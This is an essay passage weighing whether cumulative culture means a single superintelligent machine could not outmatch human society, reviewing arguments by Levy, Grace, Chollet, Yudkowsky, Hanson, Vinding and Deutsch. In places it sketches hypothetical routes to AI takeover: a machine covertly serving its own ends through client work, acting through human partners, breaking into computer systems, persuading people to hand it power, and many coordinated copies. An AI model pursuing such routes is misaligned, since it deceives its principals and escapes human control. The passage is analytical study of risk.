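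Tests of whether only humans organise actions hierarchically have so far given mixed results. Taylor, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, analysed 140 sequences of chimpanzees cracking nuts. They used a program to find repeated chunks of action, and chunks inside other chunks, then compared the chimpanzees' sequences with artificial ones in which each action depended only on the one before it. Of 29 kinds of structure in the chimpanzees' sequences, 10 never appeared in the artificial ones. People making stone tools had more complex sequences overall, but their range of complexity overlapped with the chimpanzees'.

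These results count against the idea that chimpanzees simply chain one action to the next. But the chimpanzees' sequences did not differ from the artificial ones in their number of levels, which is probably the measure closest to Morgan's hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues also warn that habit or body mechanics could produce nested actions without a nested plan.

Another possibility is that animals have trouble remembering order at all. *Sequences and animal intelligence* presents evidence for this. In one experiment, bonobos had to press one button after seeing blue then yellow, and another after any other combination of the two colours. They hadn't learned this after 2,400 trials.

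Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that the task was hard partly because its rule was arbitrary. They put a paper towel and a treat into an opaque tube above a box. If the towel went in first, it held the treat in the tube; otherwise the treat fell through. One chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart, but only after 324 trials, and too few chimpanzees completed the test to show how much the physical version helped them. People did better when the order had a physical consequence. Without one, children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11.

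Even a clear human advantage in remembering subgoals would not fully explain human culture. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* argues that a mind can use subgoals without being able to nest them indefinitely. People have this limit too, and no one holds in mind every action needed to make an electric toaster, from the mine to the shop. People divide the subgoals among themselves, write some of them down and buy things that others have already made. A better memory for subgoals may have been necessary to start this, but the plans have long been too large for any one person to remember.

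It is also hard to show that a culture has no limit. Gabora and Smith (2018), in *Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution*, define change as open-ended when no limit on potential variation is fixed in advance. A historical record can show only that a culture hasn't reached a limit yet. Earlier human species made stone hand-axes for over a million years with fairly little change, and an observer at the time might reasonably have thought that their technology had reached its limit.

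A more practical test would be whether new kinds of things appear more slowly as old ones accumulate. Researchers could count the activities that culture affects, following Elster, or the physical effects that people exploit, following Derex. But they would first have to decide what counts as new, for example whether a crossbow is a new kind of weapon or just another bow.

Growth in numbers doesn't settle whether human culture is open-ended either. *Complexity and technological evolution* criticises using a rising number of outstanding scientific contributions as evidence that technology has become more complex, since a longer list of achievements need not contain more complex ones. *Open-ended cumulative cultural evolution of Hollywood film crews* looks for lasting progress in how people make films, but we would also see a century of growth if film-making were approaching a distant limit.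 Elster acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to quantify open-endedness or whether it has any true limits.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that researchers have struggled to reproduce open-endedness in artificial evolution, and have had only genetic evolution as a natural example. Human culture is a second example, and a useful one because it seems to have changed from bounded to unbounded. With only two examples, it is still difficult to tell which of their shared features matter for open-endedness.

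### Degree, kind and threshold

*Selection shapes diverse animal minds* quotes Darwin's view that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". On this view, humans have more of the abilities they share with other animals, rather than some ability that other animals lack entirely. But a difference in degree can cross a threshold beyond which the same process has a completely different result. For example, an infection dies out if each case causes slightly less than one new case on average, but can spread through a population if each causes slightly more.

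Knowledge could behave in a similar way. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of the previous generation's stock of knowledge, K, and adds a fixed amount, a:

next K = rK + a

If each generation keeps a fraction r of the stock of knowledge K and adds a fixed amount a, the stock stops growing when additions equal losses, or a = (1 − r)K. Its limit is therefore a/(1 − r). If each generation keeps 90 per cent and adds 10 units, the limit is 100 units. Keeping 95 per cent raises it to 200, and keeping 99 per cent raises it to 1,000. Better copying raises the limit, but there is still a limit as long as some knowledge is lost.

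Now suppose that knowledge helps people to invent, perhaps because they have more things to combine. Each generation then adds a + bK, where b is the extra invention that each unit of existing knowledge makes possible:

next K = (r + b)K + a

If r + b is less than one, the stock still levels off, at a/(1 − r − b). Otherwise, additions always exceed losses and growth never stops. The table uses invented numbers for four populations that start with no knowledge and each keep 90 per cent of what they have.

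| Added in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 units plus 9% of the stock | 96 | 634 | 993 |
| 10 units plus 10% of the stock | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 units plus 11% of the stock | 105 | 1,705 | about 143,800 |

The 9 and 11 per cent populations are hard to tell apart after ten generations, but after 500, one has about 145 times as much knowledge as the other. Yet their members learn and invent in the same way and differ only slightly in how much they get out of what they know.

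Better copying could have the same effect. If the 9 per cent population kept 92 per cent of its knowledge instead of 90, r + b would rise to 1.01 and its stock of knowledge would grow exactly as in the bottom row. An improvement in either transmission or invention could therefore have taken human ancestors over the threshold, so the two are not strict alternatives. However, better copying can't help when there is nothing left to discover, as when a pigeon already flies straight home.

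If something like this happened, the enormous difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved is poor evidence of an equally large one between their minds. But individual intelligence could still have been a cause, since a modest improvement in memory or reasoning might have raised r or b just enough to start continuous growth.

The calculation shows only that a threshold is possible. Nobody has measured r or b for any species, and real knowledge isn't a single quantity. The two fractions may also change as knowledge grows. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* examines what happens when learning what earlier generations knew takes more and more time. People who spend longer learning have less time to invent, so growth could slow and stop even after a population had crossed the threshold. Specialisation and writing reduce the time each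 person needs to spend learning.

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, object that many models build in open-ended growth by assuming that it follows whenever gains exceed losses. In their own model, a society has a culture and a set of problems, both represented as strings of zeros and ones. The more closely the strings match, the more effective the culture is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A society's resources in each round are:

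resources = length of problem string × effectiveness − length of culture string × (1 − effectiveness)

If both strings have 100 digits and effectiveness is 0.8, the society gains 80 − 20, or 60 units. If effectiveness is 0.4, it loses 20 units. The society spends its resources on changing its culture and its problems, which can make either string longer or shorter. More complex problems offer larger rewards, but an elaborate culture that doesn't suit them takes a lot of resources to maintain.

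About 98 per cent of the simulated societies ran out of resources. That figure includes many settings that gave societies little chance, so it doesn't estimate how rare open-ended culture is in nature. Even under the settings that most often avoided collapse, only about 11 per cent lasted the full 10,000 rounds. When societies rejected almost every change that didn't improve the match, most survivors kept a simple culture suited to easy problems. Lasting growth required some random change as well as selection, and societies with identical settings had very different histories. If real cultures behave like this, a species could have everything it needs for open-ended culture and still, through bad luck, never develop it.

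## The argument that one smarter machine would not outmatch a society

A machine could be cleverer than any person and still be much weaker than a society of people. Several writers have used this point to argue that the first superhuman machines would have less power than Bostrom and others fear. They defend some form of step 4, the claim that greater individual intelligence would not by itself give a machine the kind of dominance humans have over other animals.

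### Levy and the Martian model

Levy separates two events that people call "the singularity". In one, machines become far more intelligent than people. In the other, the fate of people comes to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. He expects the first event some time this century, but thinks the second could come much later or take a harmless form. (Machines wouldn't even have to be clever for the second to happen. He asks readers to imagine their fate in the hands of a toddler.)

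Most people assume that the first event would bring about the second, because they think intelligence is what made humans powerful. Levy calls this the Martian model, after the novel and film *The Martian*, in which an astronaut alone on Mars survives by finding a scientific solution to one problem after another. He counts Pinker's cognitive niche as a version of it. His argument against it goes roughly as follows:

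- (a) People expect a superintelligent machine to have power over them because they think that intelligence gave humans their power.
- (b) Intelligence was necessary for human power but not sufficient, because humans also needed cumulative culture.
- (c) A machine with more intelligence than people would therefore still lack part of what made people powerful.
- (d) So people should be less confident that such a machine would have power over them.

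Levy supports (b) by citing the lost explorers, children's habit of copying even inefficient methods, and the growth of human achievements over the last 50,000 years. None of this supports his stronger statement that human problem-solving is "not very much more impressive" than that of gorillas or baboons.

The conclusion in (d) is modest. It gives a reason to ignore one argument that a machine would outcompete people, but no reason to think that a machine would not. As Levy says, people can outcompete birds without learning to fly, so a machine might outcompete people without whatever made people successful.

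People rely on culture partly because their own minds are slow and biased, so Levy considers whether a machine built without these faults could succeed by intelligence alone. He replies that even a very fast mind would need some shortcuts. Someone choosing a restaurant could go on forever considering the price, the weather and where to go afterwards, so they need a rule for when to stop. Some biases are also useful in groups, since scientists who defend their own theories and attack their rivals' may test both more thoroughly than impartial scientists would. But even if a machine needed shortcuts, they might be much better than ours. Chess programs, for example, ignore most possible lines of play and still beat the best human players.

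The other possibility Levy considers is that machines read everything people have written and then somehow bring change almost to a halt. Copying other people is useful when the world changes slowly enough for their methods still to work, but too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. If change almost stopped, human culture would have little left to add, and the machines' greater intelligence would give them the advantage. Levy thinks this is unlikely, because AI would probably make the world change faster. Machines would then need new knowledge as well as what people have already written.

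But machines could keep up with human knowledge as it grows by continuing to read what people publish. Levy accepts this in an endnote, but argues that such machines would be no threat because they would need a flourishing human culture to supply them with new knowledge. His argument holds only if the machines couldn't produce enough new knowledge themselves.

### Machines with their own culture

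Levy grants that machines could probably acquire cumulative culture, and he sees no obstacle in principle. He suggests that they might improve on the human kind by adjusting the habits that determine whose ideas spread, or by testing new practices in simulations before adopting them. He mentions one difficulty in another endnote. People may be unable to put some of their skills into words, and a machine might need a suitable body to learn them.

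After this concession, Levy no longer denies that machines could become more capable than people, and his case for optimism depends on how they would treat people. Groups whose members think alike tend to drift towards extreme views and overlook their own mistakes, so machines would benefit from people who disagreed with them. The machines might simulate other points of view, but Levy suggests it could be more efficient to consult people who already hold them. This would give the machines a reason to let people live well enough to keep inquiring. People could also adopt many of the machines' inventions, as rival human groups have adopted one another's.

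This is the weakest part of the argument. Plant breeders value the wild relatives of wheat for their genes, but they can keep the seeds in cold storage while farmers plough up the land where the plants grew. Machines that valued human diversity might likewise need only archives, a small number of people, or other machines that thought differently from themselves. Whether AI systems differ enough from one another for this is an empirical question. Levy himself says that people would be more useful to machines if they didn't fall too far behind. Even if machines had a good reason to keep people, they might have a better reason to use the land and energy for something else.

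Levy denies having given "anything like a decisive argument" that the singularity won't happen or will be benign. He says superintelligent machines might not need culture, their culture might do people more harm than good, or they might find simulated diversity more useful than real diversity. He claims only that the usual fear comes from a false intuition about human success. Many people's fear may come from that intuition, but someone can fear machines because they could think quickly and copy themselves, without holding any view about how humans came to dominate other animals.

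### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. One is the assumption that a machine cleverer than a single human could overpower humanity. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob has inherited knowledge and goods from other people, and he can coordinate with far more of them. Alice's people might hold an occasional meeting of several tribes, but Bob has instant messaging and a banking system. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own achieves almost nothing, only "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

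The comparison is persuasive because Alice is much cleverer than Bob and still far less powerful. So within the human range, someone's society can easily matter more than their intelligence. But a superintelligent machine would be outside that range. Grace anticipates this objection and argues that the human range isn't so narrow. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while she puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800 points. However, chess ratings reflect study and practice as well as intelligence, so part of that range comes from culture.

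A machine as clever as a modern genius would have a modern genius's power only if it also had the knowledge and opportunities that society gives people. Much of that knowledge is on the internet, but Grace notes that people also pick up habits and customs from those around them, and that a factory's owner benefits from design work the owner may know nothing about. Opportunities depend even more on other people, who decide whom to employ, pay, listen to or elect, and who might refuse to do any of these for a machine. If the machine's owners sold its work and kept the money, the work would increase their power instead of the machine's. The machine could still gain a little influence, for instance by writing advertisements that pleased the client and also served its own ends.

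These restrictions might last a long time, but nothing about intelligence or culture makes them necessary. People would have to choose and maintain them, although owners would often earn more by giving a capable machine more access. Grace imagines machines so persuasive that people are always in danger of willingly handing them power. A machine might also work through a human partner who had a bank account, or break into computer systems.

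Grace thinks a slightly superhuman machine would add little to what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A machine twice as clever as any person could buy a larger share of existing technology, but it couldn't use technology twice as good as everyone else's.

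Suppose the project took exactly 100,000 people three years, and a machine can do the work of ten people. Working alone, the machine would need 30,000 years. If it joined the project at the start, the project would finish about two and a half hours sooner. But 10,000 such machines, cooperating as well as people do, could match the entire workforce.

This calculation assumes that each person's work adds to the total. It often does in construction, and most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building or running its plants. The project is therefore better evidence of how much labour and equipment a bomb requires than of how much thought. When the obstacle is a hard idea, adding people may not help. In a note, Grace imagines that several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but no one can solve a problem of difficulty ten. The first machine to solve one would be only slightly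 better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity at that task.

A single machine might outdo a society at finding a flaw in a code but have no chance of building a navy. Most large projects need labour as well as ideas, and even a brilliant machine would have to get that labour from somewhere.

### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his remark that a scientist's own thinking may matter little more to a discovery than "a single transistor on a chip". No individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet thought that civilisation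 as a whole might eventually do so, but that the resulting machines would be no more able to do it alone than a person is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet had pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that evolution can let a brain depend on anything that is reliably present. The visual cortex needs light to develop properly, but the light doesn't contain the cortex's design. Similarly, we can't infer from children's need for company how much of their intelligence comes from it.

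Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Human brains are so alike, he argues, that the achievements of the best ones reveal little about the limits of very different minds. This seems right, and it also weakens Grace's observation that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But his reply doesn't show that very different minds would be powerful.

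Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the board game Go. Human players learn from a vast record of earlier games, and he thinks that even the most talented person, working out the game alone, would lose to a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from recorded human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. It played against itself and within three days was far better than any human. A single system can therefore get much further than human civilisation has on at least one problem. Yudkowsky asks why designing AI should be different.

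One possible answer is that Go is unusually easy to practise. Its rules are simple and completely known, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer. A machine trying to cure a disease would need laboratories and patients, and might wait years for a result. Mathematics and much of programming are closer to Go in this respect, so Yudkowsky's example is more relevant to them than to medicine.

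AlphaGo Zero also had a ratchet. A new version replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games between them, and the winner then generated the games from which the next version learned. The program is therefore a much better example of a machine accumulating its own knowledge in days instead of centuries than of intelligence making accumulated knowledge unnecessary. Yudkowsky similarly says that human civilisation taught itself by a kind of self-play, because it didn't learn from aliens.

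Even if a machine needs human knowledge, Chollet's argument gives little reason to think that knowledge would be hard to get. He doubted that a superhuman AI placed in a human body in the modern world would achieve more than a clever person. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asks why it couldn't absorb the internet or benefit from thinking a million times faster than people. Chollet shows at most that a mind needs some experience and outside resources. Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't tell us how much it needs, and a machine that needs three days to learn something is hardly worse off than one that needs none.

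Crivello objects that individuals are less interchangeable than Chollet's transistor comparison suggests, since Einstein discovered special relativity even though many other physicists were better placed to do so. He therefore thinks good minds are scarce at the frontier of knowledge, though he says AI is outside his expertise. He adds that people could run a million copies of a brilliant program but can't duplicate a brilliant human.

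### Firms that improve themselves

The technologist Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of companies. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and many computers to design better chips, and those chips help it design the next generation. No employee could do this alone. Yet Intel's self-improvement has never caused an intelligence explosion.

Grace makes a similar point about companies. Their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability, so much of the argument for AI catastrophe applies to them too. But few people expect companies to wipe out the human race. If something about companies prevents that, she says, people who make the argument about AI should say what it is and apply the argument only where it is missing.

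Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies are superhuman at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. A company also can't think faster than its employees or redesign their brains. Intel's engineers made better chips with each generation, but they still had ordinary human minds.

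In another example, the game Kasparov versus the World, world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, with four chess masters leading them. Nate Soares of MIRI made much the same point in a brief public reply to Grace, writing that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps".

Kasparov's chess win against thousands of people is consistent with the idea of a collective brain, in which large connected populations are good at developing technology. Kasparov had studied games that other people had been playing and recording for centuries, so he was using accumulated knowledge too. His opponents were bad at thinking about one position together. Culture mostly doesn't require that, because one person can solve part of a problem and others can adopt the solution years later. Soares's claim about companies is therefore compatible with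 Henrich's about culture.

Naam's argument is weaker. Companies may have failed to undergo an intelligence explosion because their members exchange ideas slowly and have brains that nobody can redesign, and machines need not have either limitation. *Are corporations superintelligent* distinguishes between thinking exceptional thoughts, thinking fast and having many thinkers. AI systems might combine all three, while companies mainly have the last.

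Arbital also explains why companies are fairly easy to restrain. An executive may fear prison more than he wants the company to profit, and employees generally won't help an employer kill everyone, including themselves. Rivals and governments can also respond, because their people think as fast as the company's staff. A superintelligence that no longer depended on people might escape all these checks. But a machine only slightly cleverer than a person would be in much the same position as a company, surrounded by many others strong enough to resist it.

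### Hanson and Yudkowsky on shared content

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, mainly about how far one machine could get ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought a small team might discover a few deep principles of intelligence and build a program that used them to improve itself. The program might then get so far ahead so quickly that nobody could catch up. Hanson thought a mind's abilities depend mostly on "content", meaning a huge number of separate facts, methods and small improvements. In his view, no team could produce more than a fraction of these, so the leading teams would have to trade with the rest of the world or copy from it.

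Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools made it better at inventing tools, and asked whether they would expect it to take over the world. His nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California, which developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his group to use its inventions to become better at inventing. The group was years ahead of its time, but it didn't take over anything, and other people eventually built a vast industry on similar ideas.

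Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved only a small part of the process. A mouse makes a computer easier to use, but the user still has to come up with the ideas, and Engelbart couldn't improve his engineers' brains. The same reply applies to Intel. It explains well why these groups didn't take off, but it doesn't show that a machine able to improve its own thinking would. The machine might still need thousands of separate improvements, and its competitors might copy each one soon after it appeared.

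Recent AI systems don't neatly fit either man's expectations. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which suits Hanson's emphasis on content. But they do so with a fairly general learning method, whereas in 2008 Hanson spoke favourably of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

If Hanson is right about content, a single project is unlikely to outpace all the others, but machines as a group could still outpace people. Hanson himself imagines such a future in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where cities are full of computer copies of human brains and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans own some of the wealth but do hardly any of the work.

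### One machine or many

Grace reaches a similar position for different reasons. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily surpass people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Correcting the mistake about individual intelligence might then make little difference to the danger, and she says AI might even be in a stronger position than the mistaken view implied. Her doubts concern a small number of superhuman systems, and she explicitly doesn't rule out a large set of systems that together surpass a large number of people. She thinks all the AI in the world probably couldn't take over if it were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if it were as capable as a million modern civilisations.

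The force of the argument from culture therefore depends on what kind of AI is in question.

| AI system | Does the argument give reason to doubt that it could outmatch a society? |
|---|---|
| One system slightly cleverer than a person, with no human knowledge | Yes. It would be in Alice's position |
| One such system that has read most of what people have written | Yes for work that needs many hands, but much less for a problem that needs one good idea |
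| One system that is vastly faster or cleverer than any person | Only a little, because no person or company is a close comparison |
| Many systems that start with human knowledge and share what they learn | No. They would have the advantages that made human societies powerful |

The doubt is strongest about an isolated system, but it may be hard to tell whether a system is isolated, or even whether it is one system. A company can run a hundred thousand copies of a program that work on different parts of a problem and share their results. People might call this one AI because it has one name and one owner. Yudkowsky says in the MIRI reply that it matters little whether we think of such a system as a hundred agents or as one, as long as it behaves coherently. When comparing AI with a society, too, the number of copies at work and how well they share results matter more than the number of products.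 By that measure, a hundred thousand connected copies would be much more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann.

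## Whether the gap between apes and humans could recur between humans and AI

Many warnings about AI depend on the analogy that a superintelligence would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. A thousand chimpanzees are no better at algebra than one, and if the analogy holds, a whole human society might do little better against a superintelligence than a single person would.

Bostrom applies the comparison between apes and humans to power. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a description of his book, attributes human dominance to cleverer brains and concludes that people would depend on a superintelligence as gorillas now depend on people. Bostrom had already replied to those who credit culture instead in a short essay, also titled *Superintelligence* (2009). He wrote that every invention and theory has passed through a human mind, and that brain power is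 arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. That may be true, but most of those minds built on knowledge inherited from earlier ones.

Others use the analogy to claim that humans would understand a superintelligence's plans as little as a chimpanzee understands a parliament. Power and understanding are different things, and either can exist without the other. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without understanding anything, and a prisoner may understand the guards perfectly well and still be unable to leave.

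The analogy also fits only some of the machines Bostrom has in mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, a "speed superintelligence" does what a person does, only faster, and a "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller minds. A "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom explains this last kind by comparing humans with other animals.

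### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He puts the idiot and Einstein close together because all human brains have the same parts, so they differ much less in design from one another than from a chimpanzee's brain. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Haas (2015) quotes a talk in which Bostrom makes a similar comparison, with the physicist Ed Witten in Einstein's place. Bostrom says AI would take many years to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and would pass Witten moments later.

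The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two men may have been measuring different things, since Yudkowsky was comparing the designs of brains, and similar designs can perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

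We can't tell how much room there is above humans from how widely human ability varies. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that we learn little from this about how hard the machine would be to improve. Harmful mutations could similarly produce a wide range of human ability. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to Einstein's, but he did not withdraw his claim about the space beyond Einstein.

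Intelligence also probably can't be represented on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes narrow AI as matching or beating people at particular functions, yet it appears below people on the line because it can do so few things. A machine could be far better than Einstein in some abilities and worse than the village idiot in others.

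### Steps that can be taken only once

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks the analogy misdescribes how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he says the two most important differences are symbolic language, which lets humans represent complex ideas, and technology that improves over generations. In his view, chimpanzees have neither, so each was a step from zero to one that nobody can repeat, though people can still extend both.

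He applies this to science. Biologists went from no understanding of evolution to a detailed history of life on Earth. Physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. Its knowledge might be much greater than ours, but we would not be in the position of chimpanzees, which have no physics at all.

Vinding also points out that these steps happened gradually, mostly between early humans and people today, who have similar brains, rather than when the human line split from the chimpanzee line. He concludes that a better brain in one machine would not by itself reproduce the human rise. He adds that this is no reason for complacency about AI.

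Having taken one unrepeatable step is no evidence against a different one later. Nobody can discover natural selection for the first time again, but every new ability is unrepeatable in that sense. Nervous systems and the first tools were also steps from nothing, and language came after both. The reading guide notes that people could copy a digital mind with its skills intact, which is one possible next step. Human culture has no equivalent, since every surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning.

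A good theory of what is possible can also leave nearly everything still to learn. A beginner who knows the rules of chess knows as well as any grandmaster which moves are legal, but still loses every game to one. People who know the laws of physics may similarly be a long way from the best medicines or machines those laws allow.

Chimpanzees may have added a digging stick to a fishing stem without human help, which would contradict Vinding's claim that only humans improve on their ancestors' inventions. Human technology would still have accumulated enormously more than chimpanzee technology, but the difference would be one of degree, and there is no reason why a difference of degree couldn't recur between humans and AI.

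Vinding could answer that the important step was from limited to open-ended accumulation. This is a better version of his argument, because a process that already has no limit can't lose its limit a second time. But two processes without limits can grow at very different rates. Two of the imaginary populations kept 90 per cent of their knowledge and added 10 units in each generation, but one also added 10 per cent of its stock and the other 11 per cent. Knowledge would grow without limit in both, but after 500 generations the second would know almost 29 times as much as the first.

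In a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, two researchers on risks from AI, one of them suggested that humans had crossed a threshold of intelligence that let them benefit from culture, and that self-improving machines might cross another. Vinding replies in *When Machines Improve Machines* that intelligence is not a single thing that could have a threshold. He adds that human success also depended on hands, vocal cords and upright walking, and that progress comes from many small advances that make one another possible. He is probably right that there were many causes, but many causes can produce a threshold together, as when slightly better memory and slightly better teaching allow knowledge to grow faster than people lose it.

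### What a chess rating means

Vinding uses chess to test the idea that humans occupy a narrow band. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they do better than expected against their opponents and fall when they do worse. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300 and cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. The highest rating any person has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Carlsen is therefore about 2,600 points above the beginner and only about 700 below a perfect player, whereas Yudkowsky's line would lead us to expect the larger gap to be above Carlsen.

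Chess programs have since reached that supposed ceiling. Rating lists now put the strongest, such as Stockfish, above 3600. Either the ceiling is higher than Vinding thought, or these ratings aren't on quite the same scale as Carlsen's, since they come mostly from games between programs. Even a ceiling of 4000 would leave a gap of only about 1,100 points above Carlsen, so Vinding would still be right that the human range is wider than that gap.

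But an Elo gap is a statement about results. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the weaker player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 24 points in 100 games |
| 400 | 9 points in 100 games |
| 700 | 1.7 points in 100 games |
| 1,100 | 1.8 points in 1,000 games |
| 2,500 | about 1 point in 1.8 million games |

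Vinding gives the weaker player a "winning percentage" of about 1.5 at a rating gap of 700, but this figure includes draws, which would probably account for most of that player's points. The best human player in history would therefore expect fewer than two points in 100 games against a player whose lead is small by Vinding's measure. The table also shows why the total room above humans matters less than it seems. A player with a 700-point rating lead already wins almost every game, so a further 2,000 rating points could hardly make the result worse.

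Chess therefore supports Vinding's view of how wide the human range is, but it counts against finding that width reassuring. Chess is also an unusually fair contest, because both players start with the same pieces and see the whole board. In any conflict with an AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, factories and armies, and a good chess player who starts with an extra queen can beat a much stronger one. Luck and hidden information would also matter, and they sometimes help the weaker side.

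### Describing a stronger mind

Vinding takes his strongest point about understanding from Hanson, who was answering the prediction that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". Hanson argued that goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have sciences of minds, including computer science and the study of animal behaviour, so he thinks they can understand a good deal about many possible minds, even ones much more capable than their own.

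Naam makes the same argument with an extreme case, a "Matrioshka brain", which is a star surrounded by computers that use its energy. He says he can already calculate how much computing one could do over the star's lifetime. Brains around different stars could not exchange messages faster than light. Programs inside one brain would probably compete for its finite resources, so game theory and evolutionary theory would apply to them.

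This is a real difference between people and chimpanzees, which can't calculate a limit on anything humans do. But such general knowledge leaves most practical questions unanswered. Using Naam's physics, we could work out the brain's maximum number of calculations per second, but not what it was calculating or whether it was about to take apart the Earth for materials.

Chess again shows that "understand" can mean several things. A person can learn in an afternoon roughly how a chess program searches for moves, and can confidently predict that it will win. Predicting its individual moves is much harder, since anyone who could always do that could play as well as the program. A strong player can often understand a surprising move afterwards by studying the alternatives, but neither this nor knowing how the program works is enough to beat it.

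The ability to understand a move after it is made may be the most valuable one Hanson describes. No explanation of a vaccine would help a chimpanzee decide whether to accept an injection, but a person who could not have designed the vaccine might still check the reasoning or ask for a trial. People could do the same with a machine's proposals if the machine explained them honestly and there was time to check. Hanson's argument gives good reason to think people could use honest explanations, though it gives no reason to expect machines to provide them.

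### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further than Vinding and denies that anything could be qualitatively better at thinking than a human. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he starts from the result that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. He holds that thinking is computation and that brains can do all the basic operations. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, except where they lack speed or memory, and that technology can supply both.

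*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes an earlier version of Deutsch's argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if the limit is only speed and memory, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If it is anything else, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks humans are universal explainers, able to understand whatever can be understood.

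Deutsch's two options don't cover every case. An explanation might exist but be too large or intricate for anyone to hold in mind. People could store it on a computer, but one participant in the discussion objects that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together. He says a small child can carry out the operations of Boolean logic one by one with no idea what they are for, so imitating a computation step by step is not the same as understanding it.

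Deutsch seems to recognise this distinction in the book, where he treats a universal computer and a universal explainer as different things and guesses that every true AI would be an explainer. But in the 2019 essay he argues directly from the fact that computers can imitate one another to the conclusion that humans can think whatever a machine can. That conclusion also requires the premise that someone who works through a thought mechanically has thought it, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

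Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed could be enormous. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, the person would need about 2,700 years to think through what the machine thought in one day. Deutsch answers that the same technology will speed up human thought. That may happen, but it is a forecast about engineering and about who gets the technology first, and it doesn't follow from universality.

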